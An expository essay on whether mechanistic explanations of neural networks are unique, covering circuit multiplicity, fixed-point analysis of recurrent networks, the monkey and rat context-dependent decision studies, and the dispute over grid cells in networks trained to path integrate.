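Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations fit a single artificial network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to return 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, which is the rule for the result digit in the one-bit adder. They then tested every possible part of the network and found 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly alone.

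Next they tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543. The unit h₁ in the small adding network shows how one unit can be read in more than one way. Its value is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1. If we count only 0 as "off", h₁ is an OR gate. If we count both 0 and 1 as "off", it is an AND gate.

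Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that matched the steps of each, meaning that swapping the units' activations between runs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so even this causal test could not identify the right one.

The median number of circuit readings that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

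A network's weights define a single computation, so these counts do not mean that it runs thousands of algorithms at once. Some of the ambiguity comes from reading every unit as a logic gate, when h₁ holds a count that neither label fully describes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem underspecification and recommends restricting which explanations are acceptable. The 85 circuits may instead reflect redundancy. Méloux and colleagues say that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit is enough for people who do need one, because one extra unit does not make an explanation wrong.

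Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can show that there are many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose that the right answer wins if its score is more than 4, and that four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to that score. The connections that add 1 and 4 are enough, and so are those that add 2 and 3. But the full model uses all four, so neither pair is "the" circuit.

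In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in five Pythia language models. They searched for circuits that continue a repeated sequence, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The 75 circuits they found looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but generally worked on both. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens gave different circuits. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The usual test hides these differences because it keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

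Makou and colleagues compare their result to degeneracy in biology, but the lobster models are separate circuits with different parameters. These 75 circuits are overlapping selections from only five models, so they are better evidence about the search method than about variety among networks.

Other studies suggest that the ambiguity depends on the case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests that the level of detail also matters. Circuits made of large components were much the same across tasks, while circuits made of single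 neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

### Is there a neuromodulator in a language model?

A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but the prompt can act partly like a neuromodulator by changing the effective connections between tokens. Attention heads use the current activations to set how much information passes from one token to another.

To check their method on a clear example, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. With one cue, the network had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations in six of the networks confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. A researcher who tested a network with only one of the cues would have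 missed the other rule.

A cue in the prompt is only partly like a neuromodulator. The cue enters the network like any other token, and researchers can record everything it changes, or swap it and rerun the network with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A neuromodulator changes how the neurons themselves respond, sometimes long after its release, and its presence may not show up in either a wiring diagram or a recording of spikes. Steering resembles neuromodulation in that researchers can push the activations in the same direction at every token, but it does not alter the weights or the rule by which a unit responds to its inputs.

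Researchers should also check that a circuit works on the kind of prompt used to find it before they conclude that a new prompt has switched the model to another circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used a common search method to find a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. The circuit's faithfulness was −0.62 on sentences with three people, but it was only 0.07 on the kind of sentence used to find it.

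## Explaining a population by its dynamics

Researchers can explain the pyloric rhythm neuron by neuron because the circuit is small and each cell has a clear role. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps animals follow rules and make decisions, are harder to label. One neuron's firing may depend on what the animal sees, which rule applies and what it is about to do, and a neighbouring neuron may combine the same factors differently. Researchers can learn little about what a neuron contributes from its tuning curve for any one of these factors.

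Many researchers study the path that the whole population's activity takes through state space. They look for the rule for how the activity moves from one point to the next, which they call the population's dynamics, and try to use these dynamics to explain the computation.

### Fixed points

Nobody can read this rule off a brain, but researchers can read it off a recurrent network:

next state = F(current state, input)

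A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged as long as the input stays constant. Close to a fixed point, F is almost linear:

next deviation ≈ J × current deviation

The deviation lists how far each unit is from its value at the fixed point. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly a small change in each unit affects every unit one step later. Its eigenvectors are patterns of activity that keep their shape while each step multiplies them by their eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues here describe change over time, whereas in principal component analysis they measure variance.) A pattern dies away if the size of its eigenvalue is below 1, grows if the size is above 1, and persists if the eigenvalue is exactly 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues means the activity rotates.

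A single unit is enough to show how this works. Let

next h = tanh(2h + input)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the fixed points are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The eigenvalue is the slope of the curve, which is 0.17 at the outer points and 2 at the middle one. Small deviations therefore shrink to a sixth at each step near 0.96 and double near 0. This makes the unit a one-bit memory, and an input pulse can change what it stores:

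| Time | h with a pulse of 1 | h with a pulse of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pulse | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Pulse | −0.72 | 0.80 |
| One step later | −0.90 | 0.92 |
| Two steps later | −0.95 | 0.95 |

The stable points hold the two memories, and the unstable point is the boundary between them. The weak pulse does not carry h past 0, so the unit returns to its old memory.

### Finding the points in a large network

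In a network with hundreds of units, running F forward leads only to stable points, and running it backwards leads only to points that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract activity along some directions and repel it along others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a procedure that can find all three kinds:

1. Run the trained network on its task and save many of the states it passes through.
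2. Start from each saved state and adjust it, leaving the weights alone, to minimise q = ½ × |F(h) − h|². This is half the squared distance the network would move in one step, so it measures speed.
3. Keep the fixed points, where q is zero, and the slow points, where q is so small that the network barely moves during a trial.
4. Calculate J at each point and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
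5. Start the network just beside the unstable points, see where it goes, and work out the mechanism from the resulting map.

Sussillo and Barak first tried this on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits. From 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and held the eight possible memories, 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had no obvious use. To check what the saddles did, they gradually increased the size of an input pulse. The activity passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed to a new memory, just as the single unit does at 0.

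The procedure also worked when the activity stayed far from any fixed point. A second network produced sine waves at 51 different frequencies, and its activity circled a fixed point without approaching it. The eigenvalues at that point predicted the frequency accurately. A third network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. It stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points.

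### Colour, motion and context

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used this procedure to study a decision. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether they should judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers. The monkeys learned to do the task well, and the irrelevant property only weakly affected their choices.

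The brain might do this by filtering out the irrelevant property before it reaches the neurons that make the decision. To test this, the researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which can mix spikes from several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined the averages into one population. Within the population's first 12 principal components, they identified directions that tracked the choice, the motion, the colour and the context.

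While the monkey watched, activity moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion and colour pushed it sideways, each along its own direction, and the irrelevant property pushed it almost as hard as the relevant one. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore affected the activity more than moderate motion it was supposed to judge, yet hardly influenced the choice. This is strong evidence against a filter that blocks irrelevant motion. The evidence for colour was clear in only one monkey, because the other's colour and choice signals were too similar to separate.

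Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same problem. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a context cue, and learned to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial. The researchers did not specify how it should select the relevant signal. Its average activity resembled the monkeys', so they looked for its fixed points with the sensory inputs turned off.

They found a row of fixed points in each context, with a stable point at each end, one for each choice. Each row approximated a line attractor. Activity near the line quickly returns to it, but activity on the line stays where it is, so the network can store the evidence collected so far as a position along the line.

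Both motion and colour pulses pushed the activity along this line, and the size of the initial push did not predict the final effect. Two numbers are enough to show how this is possible. Let a be the position along the line and b the activity in another direction:

next a = a + k × b

next b = 0.5 × b

When b is 0, a never changes, as a line attractor requires. Suppose that a motion pulse adds 1 to both a and b, that a colour pulse adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b, and that the context sets k:

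| Context | Pulse | a at first | One step later | Two steps later | Final a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion (k = 0.5) | Motion | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Motion (k = 0.5) | Colour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Colour (k = −0.5) | Motion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Colour (k = −0.5) | Colour | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

Every pulse starts by moving a by 1. As b dies away, it doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels the effect of the irrelevant one. The final effect is

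final change in a = (push along a) + 2k × (push along b)

The two weights in this sum, 1 and 2k, form what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. It is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. The direction of the line attractor and the selection vector are the right and left eigenvectors of J for the eigenvalue 1. The context cue can change the selection vector without changing any connection weights, by moving the activity to another part of state space, where the units have different slopes. The single unit's slope likewise fell from 2 at 0 to 0.17 at 0.96.

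The researchers found this mechanism in the network, not in the monkeys. The evidence that monkeys use it too is that their average activity resembles the network's, but only partly. In the monkeys, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while in the network they lasted until the end.

### Three mechanisms and seven rats

Other mechanisms can produce the same averages. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, started from the fact that a pulse's final effect depends on both the selection vector and the pulse itself. Context could change either of them. If the line attractor points the same way in both contexts, as it seemed to in their animals, every network that solves the task must use some mixture of three mechanisms. The example with a and b can use any of them:

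| What context changes | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse | Difference in a at first | One step later | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selection vector (k from 0.5 to −0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The input, off the line (k = 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The input, along the line (k = 0.5) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The earlier analysis had linearized the network in a way that could not detect changes in its inputs. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and analyzed them with a linearization that could. Most of the networks still relied mainly on the selection vector. But the researchers could also engineer networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of these had average activity like the monkeys', so the averages could not show which mechanism the monkeys used.

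To get better evidence, they trained rats on a version with sounds. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard about 40 brief tones a second, each high or low and from the left or right. The context determined whether the rat had to report the more common side or the more common pitch. Because the tones came at random times, they could estimate how the neurons responded to a single tone. They recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats, more than half of them in one rat.

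The effects of relevant and irrelevant tones along the choice direction differed immediately in some cases and diverged slowly in others. This varied between rats, and even between side and pitch in the same rat, although all the rats performed well. The theory predicts that behaviour should differ too. If the effects diverge slowly, context should make little difference to the influence of a tone that comes just before the decision. If they diverge immediately, context should matter equally for early and late tones. The correlation between the neural and behavioural measures was −0.73, negative as the theory predicts, even though the researchers had calculated the two measures from different tones. This is more convincing than a resemblance between averages, but it rests on only 14 points, two from each rat. The method also cannot separate the first two mechanisms in the table, because both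 are slow.

The monkey data leave the same question open. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of linear model to activity in the prefrontal cortex. In one, context changed the recurrent dynamics, and in the other it subtly changed the inputs. The two kinds fit the recordings equally well.

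The agreement among the 1,000 trained networks is poor evidence about brains, since it may reflect which solutions the training method reaches easily. Training does not always lead to one strategy, either. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* describes different strategies among networks trained on decisions that combine two senses.

### What different networks have in common

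Researchers can also ask which properties stay the same across different types of network. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three bits, generating sine waves, and adding up one of two signals depending on context. For each task, they trained networks from 30 random starting points for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

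They first measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks. The scores depended strongly on the architecture and the activation function. In the third task, trained networks with different activation functions could even be less similar to each other than to untrained networks.

The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, networks of every type stored the eight memories as stable points at the corners of a cube. In the third task, however, the arrangement differed somewhat with the activation function. The simplest architecture also stored the total in a single pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, while more complex ones spread it over many patterns with eigenvalues close to 1. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to leave out networks with an unusual number of fixed points because their method could not compare them.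 These were fewer than 10% of the networks, but they were the most likely to work differently.

Circuits can have the same arrangement of fixed points but work by different mechanisms. All three mechanisms in the rat study use the same line attractor and differ only in how a pulse moves the activity along it.

### Testing dynamics inferred from recordings

Researchers can fit a network to an animal's recorded activity, rather than train it on the animal's task, and then analyse the network's fixed points. They can test this approach on simulated activity from a system whose dynamics they know. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides five such systems, each a network trained on a task, along with ways to score the fitted models.

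One of these networks stores a memory in the timing of its activity relative to an oscillation. As the researchers gave the fitted models more dimensions, the models' match to the true firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of their hidden activity that the true hidden activity could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The model with the best fit was therefore one of the most misleading. The models had added features that the real system lacked, and their hidden activity made it look as if the network stored the memory in firing rates.

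Unknown inputs cause another problem. If researchers have to infer a circuit's input when they fit a model, the model can reproduce a lasting memory with a lasting input instead of a stable point in the circuit's dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues point out that recordings alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues warn in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that unrecorded neurons can mislead in the same way. Suppose neuron B loses a tenth of its activity at every step and neuron A copies B. Someone who records only A will see its activity fall by a tenth at each step, and the model "next A = 0.9 × A" will fit perfectly. But the model gives A a memory that belongs to B. If the researcher silences A for one step, the real neuron recovers as soon as the silencing ends, while the model's A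 stays at zero.

Wiring data can prevent some of these mistakes. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish. A model without wiring data relied on feedback within one group of neurons, although in the simulated fish that group depended on signals from another. A second model, which was given only which connections existed between the two groups, recovered their signs and the pattern of their strengths.

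### The limits of fixed-point analysis

Fixed points exist only for a constant input. This is a minor problem if the input comes in brief pulses or stays constant for long periods, because researchers can find the fixed points for each period separately. Versteeg and colleagues did this with a network that performs 15 simple cognitive tasks. In one task, it remembers an angle as a position on a ring of fixed points, and the ring rotates when it is time to respond. They think this network is at the limit of what researchers can currently interpret.

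The method is much less useful when the input changes constantly. Another of their networks controls a simulated arm and receives continuous feedback from its muscles. Even a purely linear model, which had failed on the three-bit memory, seemed to reproduce this network's activity well, because the researchers had given it the true inputs, which already contained much of the structure.

Other networks compute without settling near fixed points. Even when fixed points exist, a search of a large state space may miss some of them. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether their method would work on problems with more dimensions.

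Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no recurrent state of this kind within a forward pass. Each layer has its own weights and acts once, so a model with 40 layers applies 40 different rules and then stops. Activity has no time to settle, and the next layer may change a state that the previous one left unchanged. The model does run in a loop when it generates text, because each new token becomes part of its input. But the record of earlier tokens that it carries forward keeps growing, so it can't return to the same point as a fixed-size state could. Fixed-point analysis is better suited to language models that have a recurrent state, although their input still changes with every token.

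The idea behind the selection vector does carry over. For a small change to the activations at one layer,

change in the answer's score ≈ s₁ × (change in unit 1) + s₂ × (change in unit 2) + …

where each s is the sensitivity of the score to that unit. Researchers can calculate all of these sensitivities exactly. As with a and b, a change that seems to favour an answer at first may have no effect once the later layers have acted on it, and one that seems irrelevant may matter a lot. But the sensitivities differ from prompt to prompt and hold only for small changes, whereas a single line attractor can describe what a recurrent network does over thousands of trials.

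## Grid cells in trained networks and what a match with the brain shows

Mante and colleagues used the resemblance between monkeys and a trained network to suggest how a brain area works. Other researchers have used this kind of resemblance to argue that a group of neurons has a particular function. Grid cells are the most disputed example.

An animal can keep track of its position without landmarks by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Errors accumulate, so this method works best over short distances. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues discovered neurons in a rat's medial entorhinal cortex that seemed well suited to this. Each of these neurons, called grid cells, fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The cells belong to a handful of modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but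 are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Grid cells send signals to the hippocampus, where place cells fire at only one or a few places.

### The grid score

To decide whether a cell or an artificial unit is grid-like, researchers divide the floor into small squares and calculate its average activity in each. They shift this map over itself and record how well it matches at every shift. For a regular lattice, the result is another lattice, centred on zero shift. They then rotate that second map and correlate it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120° but not 30°, 90° or 150°, so

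grid score = lowest correlation at 60° and 120° − highest correlation at 30°, 90° and 150°

| Pattern (invented values) | 60° and 120° | 30° and 150° | 90° | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly irregular triangular lattice | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Square lattice | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The grid score measures symmetry rather than repetition, so a unit with a single triangular patch of activity can score highly. Smooth random maps sometimes score highly too, which makes them a useful null model.

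### Networks that track position

In 2018 two teams trained recurrent networks to compute position from velocity. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei's networks output two coordinates, and some of their units developed grid-like maps, though the lattices were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a more complex network to imitate place cells and found units whose maps looked more hexagonal. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

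In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found problems with both results. Real grid cells fire in a hexagonal pattern, not a square one, and the units in Banino's network had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been during training, most of the activity in that network stopped changing. Sorscher and colleagues got much more regular hexagons from a simpler network by preventing negative activity and choosing a suitable target code.

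The target code is the form the network's answer must take. It can be a pair of coordinates or a set of output units that each respond most strongly at one place. In the second case, researchers must also choose the shape of each unit's response. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already proposed a theory of why this choice matters.

A single layer of weights turns the activity of the network's internal units into the target code. Those units therefore do best if their maps contain the patterns that account for most of the variance in the target. If the output units cover the floor evenly, these patterns are waves, or stripes of activity with a certain spacing and direction. The shape of the output units' responses determines which waves are strongest. In one dimension, for a bell curve of width 1, and for the same curve minus another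 that is twice as wide and half as high, the strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

bell curve: e^(−k²/2)

bell curve with surround: e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

| Frequency k | Bell curve | Bell curve with surround |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The strongest wave in the plain bell curve has a frequency of zero, so it does not repeat. With a surround, which suppresses each output unit just outside its preferred place, the strongest wave has a frequency close to 1 and repeats across the floor. In two dimensions, waves with this spacing are equally strong in every direction, so many mixtures of them would do equally well. The ban on negative activity favours a hexagonal lattice because its troughs are much shallower than those of a square one. Two waves at right angles add up to a square lattice that ranges from −2 to 2, while three waves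 whose directions differ by 60° can add up to a hexagonal lattice that ranges from −1.5 to 3.

This derivation doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues also applied it to a network without velocity inputs, which only had to encode place-cell activity, and got the same hexagonal patterns. They acknowledged that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration.

### Eleven thousand networks

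In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often a network that learns path integration also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks around a box 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the activation function, the training method and the encoding of the target position. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

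Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few passed this lenient test for grid cells. None of the networks trained on simple target codes, either coordinates or plain bell curves, developed grid cells. Lattices appeared reliably only with a "difference of softmaxes", which subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one after dividing each by its total across all the output units. Earlier papers had described an ordinary difference of bell curves, but their code used the softmax version. The theory predicts that the ordinary version produces lattices within a narrow range of settings. Of 1,086 networks, only one scored better than the softmax networks, and two others with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

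The successful networks also lacked important properties of real grid cells. Almost all had a single module, whose spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the target bumps. Real place cells vary in width and often fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target code these features, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids came from choices researchers had made in order to get them, in effect building the answer into the training target. They thought it highly unlikely that such models would have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them. This resembles circular analysis, except that the researchers selected a training setup instead of a set of voxels.

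The low overall rate is not strong evidence on its own, because it depends on which settings the researchers tried, and there is no natural way to sample them. But they concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have made grids more common. The comparison between target codes is more convincing, because changing the code made the grids disappear while the networks continued to perform the task.

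### The reply and the newer objectives

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and answer this reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They say Sorscher's group argued that the theory already explained when grids should appear, that the softmax target worked over a range of widths, and that even plain bell curves could produce lattices with the right settings.

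In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres, the grids were highly sensitive to the width, even in networks as large as the reply's. The lattices from plain bell curves were square, and they depended on a high learning rate, a particular training algorithm and randomly switching off half of the units in one layer during training, none of which path integration requires. They also found that preventing negative activity produced square lattices alongside the hexagonal ones, although the theory favours hexagons.

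The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Sorscher and colleagues' theory also implies that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells, and their 2023 article lists the surround as one of two biological constraints. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the article's highlights and summary mention path integration but not the surround. The two sides disagree more about whether the surround is biologically realistic. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

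Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review two decades of theories and take a middle position. They don't consider the sensitivity to settings a decisive objection, since the brain might simply use the right ones. They are more concerned that nobody has observed place cells with the required surround. They also argue that path integration contributes to the grid pattern, because without it, models based on the surround produce lattices in two orientations, 30° apart. When the network also has to path integrate, the lattices line up, as they do in a real module.

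Aligned lattices make it easy to update a position. If a cell fires at several unrelated places, its activity and a step north don't determine which cell should fire next. In a grid module, a step north from any of a cell's firing places leads to the same next cell. The disadvantage is that the whole module's activity is the same at each of those places, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Dorrell and Whittington therefore regard grid cells as a good code for path integration, but not the most efficient code for position.

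Newer training objectives try to produce grid cells without giving the network a surround to copy. One asks the network to give different places different patterns of activity, with a penalty for each pair of places that depends on

confusion = e^(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two patterns in state space, in units that the researchers choose. Increasing d from 0 to 1 lowers the confusion from 1 to 0.61, while increasing it from 3 to 4 lowers it by only 0.01. The network therefore gains most by separating places that it still confuses, and several modules together do this better than one. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in. One is by Dorrell and colleagues and the other by Schaeffer's group, and both combine this objective with path integration.

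*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trains a network to predict its next sensory input from its movements and distorted versions of earlier inputs. The network develops both grid and place cells, so researchers did not have to supply place cells as a target.

The people who designed these objectives also knew what grid cells look like, so a better test is whether the theories correctly predict what happens in situations that did not guide their design. Theories of path-integrating codes almost always predict regular lattices in three dimensions too, but recordings from animals moving in three dimensions show irregularly scattered firing fields. Dorrell and Whittington consider this an open problem.

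### From a match to a purpose

The original argument from networks to brains has four premises:

1. Networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells.
2. They develop them because of path integration.
3. The brain's grid cells resemble those in the networks in the respects that matter.
4. The cause in the networks is also the cause in the brain.

It concludes that the brain has grid cells because they help it path integrate.

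The first premise is true only of some networks. The second needs a comparison with networks trained on something else. Following Bayes' rule, finding grid cells should change the odds that a system was trained on path integration by

new odds = old odds × (chance of grids with path integration) / (chance of grids without it)

Networks trained on the right target code, with no negative activity, develop hexagonal firing patterns with or without path integration, so hexagons are little evidence that the brain's grid cells serve path integration. Networks can also path integrate without grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes one that uses units resembling place cells instead. The task therefore doesn't require grid cells, though the brain may still use them for it. Aligned lattices would be better evidence than hexagons alone, because they have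 been hard to produce in models without path integration.

Sorscher and colleagues had evidence for the third premise besides the grid scores. They applied the method of Sussillo and Barak to their network and found slow points arranged roughly on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The recorded activity of real grid cells has the same shape. Sorscher and colleagues also used their network's units to predict the activity maps of 778 neurons from rats' entorhinal cortex. The predictions were almost as good as those from another animal's neurons. But randomly generated maps with the same averages and correlations as the real ones did essentially as well, so this success is little evidence that the network computes like the brain.

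Schaeffer and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a network's score for predicting neural activity partly reflects its dimensionality, because higher-dimensional activity gives the regression more patterns to combine. Across five network architectures, those with a higher participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, tended to predict mouse neurons better. They cautioned that this correlation is not strong evidence, though two other groups found similar relationships for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

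Grid-like units might not matter to the network's performance. Sorscher and colleagues found that ablating the units with the highest grid scores harmed path integration much more than ablating those with the lowest. But Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a version of the same network in three environments and found that removing units with high grid scores did about as much harm as removing random ones. The network depended much more on 604 of its 4,096 units, most of which had striped maps. Removing 200 of these destroyed the torus and almost all of the network's ability to path integrate. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, compared with about 89 expected by chance.

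The two experiments may not conflict, because they used different controls and different training. High-scoring units could matter more than the lowest-scoring units but no more than random ones, if the lowest-scoring units contribute less than average. Whether or not the results conflict, a high grid score does not show that a unit performs the path integration.

The fourth premise looks doubtful for these networks. Dorrell and Whittington cite a 2025 analysis in which the striped units track movement along separate directions, and the network then builds grid units from them to match its target code. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, the grid cells track movement themselves. Some cells fire only when the animal is at a point on the lattice and facing a certain way, and they pass activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Connections inferred from spike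 timing fit this model. No one has yet reported a trained network that uses the same mechanism.

The conclusion may still be true. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* notes that damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration. In a 2018 experiment, Mariana Gil and colleagues disrupted grid cells in mice while leaving other spatial cells intact, and the mice got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call such evidence specific and strong, whereas Sorscher and colleagues think it is still hard to separate grid cells cleanly from the rest of the area. Their disagreement is about animal experiments, which are far more direct evidence than a resemblance between the brain and a trained network.

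### Features that recur across models

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they find the same feature in several models, because its recurrence doesn't by itself show that any good network needs it. *Zoom In* hypothesized that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If so, explaining one model could save much of the work of explaining the next.

The grid-cell experiments show how agreement across architectures can mislead. Sorscher and colleagues tested three very different architectures. With broad bumps as targets, all three developed square lattices. Adding a surround to the targets made the patterns irregular in all three, and preventing negative activity as well made them hexagonal. The networks agreed because they shared a target code and a constraint, but a researcher who had varied only the architecture could have concluded that hexagonal grids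 are universal.

Language models share even more, since most are transformers that learn to predict the next token, and their training texts overlap heavily. Heap and colleagues' experiments with random weights showed that features can score well on interpretability because of structure in the text alone. Two models might therefore have matching features for a word only because both receive that word as input. Researchers can check this by looking for the same matches between randomized copies of the models. Training the models on different text would show whether the features depend on shared data.

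The method of analysis also affects how often features recur. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different individual features, so low recurrence across models is weak evidence that they represent different things. High recurrence is also weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

The answer also depends on what researchers compare. Those autoencoders' subspaces match more closely than their individual features. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 circuit studies in which the algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried them out. Researchers who claim universality should therefore specify whether they mean a feature, a subspace or an algorithm.

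Researchers can make such a claim more convincing by varying the data, architecture and analysis separately, and by ablating the feature in each model to see whether the same behaviour changes. A feature that recurs only because of shared data could still be useful for monitoring models trained on that data. But it might do little in any of them. Schøyen and colleagues' grid units, for example, seemed to do little in a network that relied mainly on its striped units.

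## What full access to the weights removes and what it leaves

Researchers can remove any unit from a network, run the network again, and put the unit back, so they can test whether grid units matter. Chris Olah listed advantages of this kind in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He said he knew little about neuroscience, but thought that interpretability researchers had a much easier job and should exploit this ruthlessly.

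Researchers can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to millions of images, without noise or synaptic fatigue, and return to the same units later. They can also read all the weights. When Lappalainen and colleagues copied digit-classifying networks, knowing the weights helped far more than knowing only which units were connected. Researchers can also fix any activation or edit any weight. By 2021, they had removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating units, and had blinded a game-playing network to one enemy without harming its other skills. Two laboratories can also study exactly the same network, whereas every animal has a different brain. For example, any laboratory with a copy of InceptionV1 can examine unit 4c:447, which Olah and colleagues describe as a car detector.

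Image networks repeat the same units across the image, so people can study every distinct one. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early visual layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1.

Olah's list also included feature visualization, in which researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it to activate a unit more and more strongly. Whatever appears in the image should be there because it activates the unit, so a complete dog's head would show that the unit detects more than an ear. Of the advantages on the list, this one has held up worst. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such images can look convincing while having little to do with what the network computes.

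Olah made a similar case to neuroscientists in a keynote at the 2026 Cosyne conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, Olah argued that if researchers can't figure out language models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. The attendee, a neuroscientist, agreed that the models are easier to study. But many people in the audience had stayed in neuroscience because they wanted to understand animals, so the argument gave them little reason to switch to studying models.

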